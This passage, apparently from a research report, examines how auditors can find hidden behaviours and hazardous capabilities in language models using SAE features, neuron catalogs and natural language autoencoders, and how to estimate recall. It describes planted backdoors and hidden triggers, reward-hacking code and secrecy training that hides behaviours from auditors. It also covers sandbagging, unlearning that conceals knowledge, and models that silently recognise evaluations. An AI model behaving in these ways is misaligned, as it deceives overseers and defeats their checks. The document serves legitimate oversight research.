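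One feature, for example, fires on discussions of backdoors in software, but also on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside. "Backdoors" is a reasonable label, but the feature seems to respond to something more like secret access in general.

### Levels of evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, grade the evidence separately for each kind of claim. Two of their claims matter most here:

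| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | The label fits selected texts that activate the feature | The label predicts which unseen texts activate the feature | The label also passes tests on near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature helps produce the model's answer | The feature fires when the model gives such answers, or an edit without proper controls changes the answer | A targeted edit changes the answer as predicted | The edit has controls for reconstruction error, and researchers have tested for other routes to the same result |

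The evidence for a newly written label is weak. An ordinary detection score can make it moderate, and tests on harmless virology protocols could strengthen it further. But even the best evidence in the first row establishes only what the feature responds to.

Researchers found features that fire when a model reasons through a problem, which suggested that the features represent abstract reasoning. Others then tested this interpretation by inserting typical cue phrases into different text and by rewording reasoning without changing its meaning. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that counterexamples from such tests can weaken the original interpretation, because a feature may respond to a phrase like "let me check" rather than to the act of checking.

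Evidence in the second row is closer to what an auditor wants because it concerns what the model does with a feature. The survey's other two kinds of claim are that a feature predicts some outcome and that it can control the model's output. None of the four is a claim that the model can do a particular task, so an auditor could have excellent evidence for all four and still not know whether the model's advice about a virus would work.

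### Editing a feature while the model runs

In an intervention, researchers change a feature's strength while the model is running and see how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues set a feature for unsafe code to five times its highest observed strength, and Claude wrote a short program with a memory bug it normally avoids. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the code Claude writes.

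The edit itself can cause problems. Let $h$ be the model's activations, $z$ the list of feature strengths, and $D$ the table of feature directions, so that $Dz$ is the sum of all the directions multiplied by their strengths. With a fixed offset $b$ and the reconstruction error $e$, the activations are

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

Suppose a researcher changes the strengths from $z$ to $z'$. The simplest method is to replace the activations with $b + Dz'$, but this also deletes $e$, which held up to 35% of the variance in the Claude dictionaries. If the model then does worse, the missing error could be the reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that leaves the error in place:

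$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

To switch off a feature that has strength 3, the researcher subtracts 3 times its direction and leaves everything else unchanged. If $z' = z$, the formula returns the original activations exactly.

Suppose a model answers 70% of virology questions correctly, and its score falls to 50% when an auditor uses the simple method to switch off a virus feature. The auditor then runs the reconstruction with no feature changed, and the model scores 52%. Nearly all of the drop came from losing the reconstruction error, and the feature may account for only about two points.

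Researchers also need to compare the edit with a random one of the same size. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. They pushed the activations in a direction that earlier work had used to detect backdoors, but this worked no better than pushing in random directions. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage such pushes do to a model's written answers, so researchers checking for side effects should read some of those answers too.

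The size of the push matters as well. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a searchable website, records how Qwen3-8B answered when asked who it was while each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. When one neuron was pushed up, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus." An auditor who searched the site for smallpox would find a neuron with a large effect on the output, but the answer contains no virology. The pushes were up to 1.25 times the typical length of the model's activations, and in about 4% of cases the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, which is enough strange answers that a few are bound to sound dangerous.

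Strongly amplifying a feature can also make a model do things it otherwise wouldn't. Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made Claude alternate between racist rants and criticizing itself for them. Templeton and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean Claude would say such things in normal use.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

Even an edit with the right size and the right effect may work in a way that the model normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example with three activations. The model's output is the sum of the second and third:

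$$g(h) = h_2 + h_3$$

On text A the activations are $(2, 0, 1)$, so the output is 1. On text B they are $(0, 0, 0)$, so the output is 0. The whole difference in output comes from the third activation.

A researcher who doesn't know this tests the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two activations. The researcher runs the model on text B but gives it text A's value along $v$. That value is $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$ for A and 0 for B, so the edit adds

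$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1, 0)$$

The edit raises the output on text B from 0 to 1, matching text A, without changing the third activation. It takes the difference between the texts in the first activation, which has no effect on the output, and adds it to the second, which was 0 on both texts. The matching output can therefore make it seem that the researcher has found the direction the model uses, even though the edit worked in another way.

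Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in real language models, both in recalling facts and in identifying which person a sentence was about. The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a part of the model that doesn't store it. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is less likely when researchers edit the running activations that pass between layers than when they edit inside the MLP blocks. This is somewhat reassuring for the Claude dictionaries, since Templeton and colleagues trained them on the running activations.

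The opposite mistake is possible too. If a model has two routes to the same answer, switching off a feature on one of them may not change the answer, even though the model normally uses that feature.

For an audit, it may not matter much whether an edit works through the same computation the model normally uses. If an edited model writes a long, correct solution to a hard problem, most of the knowledge must already have been in the model, because an edit along a single direction can't contain a detailed solution. An edit that only changes the subject or tone of an answer is much weaker evidence of capability, and in either case someone has to grade the answer.

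### What neurons have added to safety work

The November 2026 study by Shone and Dunlap on using neurons for safety tested several of these uses. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and the words they make a model more likely to write. This process was similar to an auditor's search of a catalog.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons are therefore most attractive for rare hazards, where an auditor has few examples to train a classifier on. But detecting harmful text only requires recognizing its subject.

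The study also tested whether neurons help an auditor find behaviors added to a model by finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the test used 58 models with a hidden behavior and 10 without one. Claude Opus 5.5, the auditor, examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. It was right 40% of the time when it could see only the model's output, and 61% when it could also push the model in the directions that finetuning had changed most. Adding information about neurons raised this to 75%.

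One of the models would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behavior never appeared in the output, but the auditor with neuron information identified it all three times. This is the strongest argument for looking inside a model, because the auditor could use the internals to find a condition that nobody had thought to test.

Hazardous capabilities are probably harder to find this way. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which narrows the search to whatever changed. If a model learned about pathogens in its original training, the auditor has no earlier version without that knowledge to compare it with. The hidden behaviors were also mostly habits, such as repeating false facts, rather than difficult skills. But finetuning seems to reuse neurons for much the same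 functions they already had, so a catalog's labels for the original model may still be useful afterward.

### When a model fails a test but still has the knowledge

Behavioral tests can miss capabilities too, as Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning illustrates. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help with cyberattacks. Developers usually check it by giving the model a multiple-choice test on the subject, and a score near 25% on four-option questions looks like success.

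Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had undergone cybersecurity unlearning and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They recorded which option each model chose on 1,987 questions and the probability it assigned to each option. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still assigned the highest probability to the correct answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack, but the low scores overstated how much knowledge unlearning had removed.

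Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a controlled study. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten something, but the researchers got different results when they changed the questions. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a chance-level score on a subject for which the model has many detailed features. The features don't prove that the model has the knowledge, but they justify a second test of a different kind.

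A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. When Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, since a fluent description can be wrong.

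### Combining features with behavioral tests

Features help auditors decide what to test. Auditors can't test a model on every dangerous technique, and a feature that matches "tampering with substations" gives them a reason to include that technique. They can then have the model attempt a realistic task in a safe setting and ask an expert to judge the result. If the model refuses, they learn about its propensity to attempt such tasks but still don't know whether it can do them.

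A good test can change the auditor's estimate far more than a match can. The auditor in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a capability. Suppose 80% of models with the capability would pass the test, compared with 2% of models without it. A pass would then raise the estimate to about 82%, and a failure would lower it to about 2%.

Those figures hold only if the model does its best. If a model with the capability would pass only 20% of the time, because it usually refuses or recognizes the test, a failure lowers the estimate only from 10% to about 8%. Information from inside the model is most valuable in this situation. If there are signs that the model has recognized the test or is holding back an answer, the auditor has reason not to rely on the failure.

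### When no feature matches

A model may have a capability even if a perfect search finds no matching feature, because it can combine ordinary features into a skill that has no entry of its own in the catalog. The question about Kobe Bryant shows this on a small scale. To name the capital of the state where he played basketball, Claude relied most on features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When Templeton and colleagues asked about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors, while the California feature had little effect. The model could answer both questions by combining features it also uses for many others.

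A catalog can't have an entry for every combination of features because there are far too many. A thousand features for everyday technical knowledge can form about 8 trillion sets of five, while the largest Claude dictionary has 34 million features. Most of those sets would be useless, but an auditor can't tell from the labels which ones would combine into a dangerous skill.

An auditor who finds no matching feature should therefore still test the model, preferably on whole tasks. Requiring the model to break into a practice network from start to finish tests whether it can combine skills such as scanning, handling passwords and writing scripts, even if the auditor doesn't know which features are involved. Separate questions about each skill wouldn't show this.

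## What tests with planted behaviors have shown

If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore train a behavior into a model and check whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can discover it, as in the test of neuron tools on 58 finetuned models. AuditBench is the most useful test of this kind for judging feature labels, because it compares them with eleven other tools on the same models.

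### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy. Some are easy to notice, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations. One model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

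Each behavior comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. The researchers planted it by training a model on either 6,000 conversations, half of them examples of the behavior, or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. Asking the resulting models about the behavior often revealed it, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected the revealing answers, had a language model edit the behavior out of them, and trained the models on the edited versions. A tougher form of this training also penalized the original answers.

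The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5 running as an agent, meaning that it used tools and chose its own next steps. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the run succeeded if a judge model found the behavior among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

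The test was lenient in allowing the agent ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
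| The same three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool has the model continue the beginning of a text, without any chat format. A second language model writes up to 100 varied beginnings at a time. Without the second model, this method was no better than chat, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

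The 58.0% is an average of very different results. On the models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because continuing a document closely resembles how those models learned about the behavior. On the models trained with conversations and the tougher form of secrecy training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of test model is most like a real model with a hidden behavior.

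### What feature labels added

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran 50 fixed prompts through each model and took the 50 strongest features at every token. They used a dictionary from Goodfire, apparently the same one that Jiang and colleagues used to search for texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features about grammar and tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent received the labels of the remaining features.

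These labels gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They helped most visibly with a model that is skeptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. The agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to keep asking about AI policy until the bias showed.

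But two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. A third tool, an activation oracle, succeeded in 14. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Sheshadri and colleagues also picked this case as an illustration from many comparisons, so some of the jump from 1 to 8 may be luck.

Other internal tools did somewhat better than SAEs, but only on easier models. On models trained with documents and the milder secrecy training, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the tougher secrecy training, they lowered it by three or four points. None of the five helped find the model that favors Anthropic researchers. The agent found that one by having the model write the user's messages. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

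### Having the evidence and missing the answer

In one planted behavior, the model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect and presenting it as a full solution. The SAE tool returned the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" for this model, which is very close to the right subject. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. It missed the behavior because it didn't give the model an impossible problem and look at how the code passed the tests.

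Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can supply good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. The search succeeds, but the audit fails at the last of the four links, where the auditor has to recognize what a match means. The same failure occurred without tools that examine the model's internals. One model becomes increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri, an automated testing program, described this behavior in its summaries, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery.

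Part of the difficulty is that evidence looks much clearer to someone who already knows the answer. To compare tools with less effort, the researchers showed a judge model the true behavior and asked whether a tool's output pointed to it, which is easier than inferring the behavior from the output. A test of a feature catalog could have the same flaw. Testers who know which hazard they planted will immediately see that "industrial automation" is relevant, while a real auditor might overlook it.

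A tool can also make an audit worse. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behavior. Their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Pushing a model toward honesty did more harm, because the model often admitted to misconduct it hadn't been trained in, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. A catalog search for hazards returns many alarming labels on harmless features, so it could easily waste an auditor's time in the same way.

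The gap would probably be smaller with a better auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. In the neuron test, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor, extra information from inside the model did raise the success rate.

### Why AuditBench doesn't settle the question

AuditBench provides evidence about feature labels, but it didn't test searching them. The SAE tool took no input and always returned the features that fired on the same 50 prompts, so the agent couldn't search for "test cases" or "Russia". If none of the prompts related to the planted behavior, the features most closely connected with it were unlikely to appear. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about $P(Q \mid F, L)$, the chance that an auditor's query matches a good label. Goodfire also trained the dictionary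 on Llama before any behavior was planted, so a behavior that was new to the model might not have had its own feature.

The other limit, which matters more for this subject, is that most of what Sheshadri and colleagues planted were propensities rather than hazardous capabilities. Llama could already flatter people and argue against regulation, and the extra training only made it more inclined to do so. But a model audited for a bioweapons capability may have the skill and no inclination to show it. Even the most harmful of the 14 behaviors, such as slipping exploitable flaws into the reward functions the model writes for training other AI systems, are propensities.

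Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than those a model learns in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow finetuning changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations. A capability learned from documents scattered throughout training would not produce this kind of change.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, UK researchers Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game that was closer to a capability audit. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and another tried to catch them. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game ended, and found no strong evidence that SAEs would have let the second team win.

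### Describing an activation on demand

The activation oracle's result of 14 out of 16 suggests that an auditor may do better with a description of what the model is currently representing than with a list of stored labels. But researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't need known answers.

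An NLA works like an SAE, except that it rebuilds the activations from a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation $h$ takes the place of one word in the prompt.
2. The verbalizer writes a description $z$.
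3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces its best guess at the activation, $R(z)$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error:

$$L = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favors the ones that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, as Anthropic explains in its introduction to the method.

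That formula doesn't require readable English, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model. So they first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and later penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the summaries' style. The finished NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, similar to the 65% for the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

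### What the descriptions have found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, which Samuel Marks and colleagues had built for an earlier auditing test. Agents with NLAs found the root cause of the model's misbehavior more often than agents with the comparison tools. They could do so without seeing the data that had caused the misbehavior, whereas earlier methods needed that data.

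NLAs have also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the apparent trigger, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English message. This led the researchers to a batch of faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

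Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal information the model detects but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's author. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for nearly every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is the most encouraging result for a capability audit, because audits are difficult when a model can't or won't reveal information it has. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model could have learned much the same without looking inside Qwen.

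Descriptions were less useful for explaining why a model did something. In another of their tests, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the hint had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

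### How much of a description is true

NLAs make things up. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the descriptions from four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and had a language model check each claim against the source text. It judged between 76% and 93% of the claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gives three different names, all invented.

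Some of these claims may still be right about the model, because the text wouldn't support a claim about a thought that isn't in it. The descriptions also contain plenty of real information, since a judge who saw only a description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can apparently get the subject right and most of the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern, and advise reading the descriptions for themes and for claims that recur over several tokens.

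More training doesn't fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level as training went on. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both became more common as the reconstructions improved. They trace part of the problem to what the training rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and for activations of length 1 the lowest average error it can reach is

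$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, and so do all four directions together, so the error is 2 with or without the description. The verbalizer earns nothing for being right.

Lek and colleagues propose also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now earns a reward because it distinguishes the two. This slowed the growth of invented claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information. Bazzani and Mossing got more accurate descriptions by having a judge reward true claims and penalize false ones briefly at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions.

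*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The test ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and picked the one whose output was closer to the real activation. It picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. It did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with versions of the true description that had one, two or four claims changed, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the false version differed only in saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". On average, changing one claim like this moved the output 0.06 degrees further from the real activation, while light rewording that kept the meaning moved it by 1.78 degrees.

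This is a small test of one NLA. The result for single claims comes from 35 conversations, and its margin of error includes 50%. The test also treats the NLA's original description as true. In the figures from Lek and colleagues, a released NLA for the same model had the worst record of the four, with 93% of its claims unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim gives the reconstructor nothing to detect, and even a perfect judge would score about 50% on those pairs. The score may therefore understate what the reconstructor can do, but if it does, that is because the descriptions are so often wrong, which is itself a problem for auditors.

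*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the method on principle. Reconstructing an activation from its description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is correct. Similarly, a library call number is enough to find a book but doesn't show whether the book's title is accurate. The paper applies this objection even to the strongest evidence for NLAs, which is that descriptions mention being tested more often when Claude is in an evaluation than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers make the evaluation more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations encoded only how artificial a prompt looks.

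### A stored catalog or a fresh description

An NLA isn't limited to a fixed set of entries, so it can describe an unusual combination that no SAE feature represents, such as false readings on a control room screen during an attack. But it can only describe an activation that has occurred, so an auditor has to find a prompt that makes the model use the hazardous knowledge. Searching a catalog with examples has the same weakness, but a stored catalog can at least bring up a hazard that the auditor never thought to write a prompt about. NLAs also usually read a single layer, and the choice of layer can matter. On some models trained to keep a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing found that the word showed up more reliably when they gave the NLA activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

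For repeated use, a catalog takes less work than an NLA. Labeling the features takes a small amount of compute once, and each search after that takes almost none. An NLA has to write a new description for every activation the auditor wants to read. If each description takes 150 tokens, covering every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 1.5 million tokens, which someone then has to read. Bazzani and Mossing reduce this by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With stretches of 64 tokens, the same transcript needs only about 156 descriptions. This worked well for catching a model that had invented records, because the signs of invention ran through the whole passage. It worked badly for secret words, which mostly appeared at the start of an answer and were obscured by the averaging.

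Feature labels and NLA descriptions differ most in how an auditor can check them. A label describes one fixed direction, so several people can test it on thousands of texts, compare it with near misses, and edit the feature to see what changes, adding to the evidence over time. An NLA's description concerns one activation at one moment, and a second description of that activation will be worded differently and may include different invented details. Auditors can still use a description to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and steered the model using the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two versions. Claude changed the rhyme about half the time.

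Descriptions and SAE features work better together than either does alone. In one test, a rigged calculator gave Claude the answer 492 to a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. The researchers then checked this with SAE features and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. An auditor investigating a hazard could likewise use descriptions to learn what to search the catalog for.

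### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic has largely moved to the newer approach. Lindsey gives several reasons why the interpretability team turned to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. One is that developers can learn less and less from what a model writes down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the model was representing at the time.

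Those questions concern things a model has done, so a description of its activations suits them well. The new priorities are less directly aimed at whether a model could do something it has never tried. According to Lindsey, turning activations into text has proved more workable than fully explaining a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this approach, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

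## Measuring recall when the number of hazards is unknown

Recall depends on the total number of hazardous features in the catalog, which an auditor doesn't know. Lawyers and medical reviewers have developed several ways to estimate how much a document search missed, and most of these also work on a feature catalog. But hazards are much rarer than relevant documents, so the estimates will usually be less precise.

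### Sampling what the search left behind

The most direct method is an elusion test, in which the auditor checks a random sample of the features the search did not return. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed items that are relevant.

The law firm Sidley describes a US patent case about neck-worn fans in which the court ordered such a test. The leftover documents included those that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and rejected. According to the ruling on FindLaw, one company had 590,706 leftover documents, sampled 2,397 of them, and found two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 relevant documents among the leftovers, but because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 1,800.

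An auditor will usually find nothing in the sample, because hazards are so rare. If a share $p$ of the leftover features is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a random sample of features contains no hazards, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share of the catalog is about 3 divided by the sample size. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 3,000 sampled features include no hazard, the share could still be 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 features in a catalog of one million. If the search had found 10 hazardous features, its recall could be as low as 1%. Other confidence levels are possible, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for clinical trials.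 At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

The rule also assumes that the auditor would recognize any hazardous feature in the sample. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an auditor recognizes only 70% of hazardous features, the limit rises from 1,000 to about 1,430. The auditor should judge each sampled feature by the texts that activate it, because relying on labels would repeat the mistakes that may have hidden the feature from the search.

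A low elusion rate can be compatible with poor recall, because a tiny share of a large remainder may still be more than the search found. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, therefore test recall itself. Suppose a search has found $s$ features and the auditor wants to show that recall is at least $\tau$. The smallest number of missed features that would put recall below the target is

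$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{s}{\tau} - s \right\rfloor + 1$$

If $K$ of the catalog's $N$ leftover features are hazardous, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is roughly $(1 - n/N)^K$. The auditor can stop once a sample with no hazards is large enough to bring this probability below 5%. If the audit has already found 10 hazardous features and the target is 90% recall, $K$ is 2, the smallest number of missed hazards that would put recall below the target. The auditor then has to check about 776,000 of a million leftover features without finding a hazard.

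The same difficulty arises in real reviews. In one of the computer science reviews that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen used as tests, the search had found 45 of 47 relevant papers, and 5,029 papers were still unread. To show that recall was at least 95%, the reviewers would have had to rule out three or more missed papers. By the formula above, that would have required reading about 3,200 more papers without finding a relevant one.

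Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* gives similar estimates for legal searches. If a share $\rho$ of the collection is relevant, a test that passes only if the sample contains no relevant items needs a sample of about $12/\rho$ to show that recall is at least 70%. For 20 hazards in a million features, that is 600,000 features. The test also often fails searches that meet the 70% target, because the sample is more likely than not to contain a relevant item unless recall is above 94%. One borderline judgment can change the result.

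An auditor who fails the test may search a little more and draw a new sample, repeating this until a sample contains no hazards. Lewis and colleagues warn that this makes the final result too optimistic. If recall stays just below the target and each test has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40%.

Small samples can make an incomplete search look perfect. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search has found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. An evaluator checks 100 documents that the search returned and 100 of the 100,000 that it didn't. There is about a 5% chance that the second sample contains no relevant documents, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. The average estimate over many such samples is 31%, which is also too high. Webber points out that this gives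 people who evaluate their own work a reason to keep their samples small. He recommends also reporting a confidence interval, calculated by simulating how many relevant documents each group could contain given the sample results.

### Spending more of the sample on likely hazards

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor divides the leftover features into groups and samples the more suspicious ones more heavily. According to Webber, this makes the estimate more accurate when the groups contain different shares of relevant items.

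Suppose 5,000 of a million leftover features fired on texts about known hazards or had a suspicious label from at least one labeler. The auditor has time to check 3,000 features and uses 2,500 of those checks on the suspicious group. If none is hazardous, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 4 hazards remain in that group. The other 500 checks must cover the remaining 995,000 features. Even if those checks also find no hazards, by the rule of three, about 6,000 could still remain there. Stratified sampling therefore gives the auditor a much tighter bound for the suspicious features than for the catalog as a whole.

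This may still be a sensible use of time, because most hazards are probably in the suspicious group. But that assumption is most likely to fail for hazards that nobody thought to look for.

The auditor should also recheck some of the features they dismissed from the search results. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only unreviewed documents overstates recall because it leaves out relevant documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. In a feature catalog, an auditor could easily reject a relevant feature labeled "industrial automation" in the same way.

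### Planting hazards for the auditor to find

Researchers can avoid some of this sampling by testing the auditor on hazards they planted. If true recall is $R$ and the trials are independent, the chance of finding all $n$ planted hazards is $R^n$. For example, $0.9^{29}$ is 4.7%, so if the auditor finds 29 out of 29, researchers can be 95% confident that recall is at least 90% for hazards of that kind.

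| Recall supported at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Lewis and colleagues use the same calculation for legal searches, and the figures for 80% recall match theirs. Their method starts with a random sample of relevant documents that reviewers set aside before the search. Nobody can draw a random sample of unknown hazards, so even 299 successes show only that an auditor can find hazards similar to the planted ones.

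The trials also have to be independent. If researchers plant all 29 hazards with the same kind of training, the hazards may all leave the same trace in the model. An auditor who learns to spot that trace will find them all, and the experiment will be closer to one trial than to 29. AuditBench's results depended heavily on the method used to plant the behaviors, which suggests this is a serious problem.

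Planted hazards may also be easier to find than natural ones, because finetuning may leave clearer traces and researchers are likely to choose hazards whose names labelers and auditors already know. A fair test would train and label a new dictionary after the hazard is planted, so that the hazard has a chance of getting its own feature.

It may be better to use something the model has already learned. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) describes how the librarian Wilfrid Lancaster did the equivalent in his test of the medical database Medlars. He measured recall for 299 real requests, using relevant articles identified outside the system. Nobody had planted these articles, but articles that people already know may be easier to find than obscure ones.

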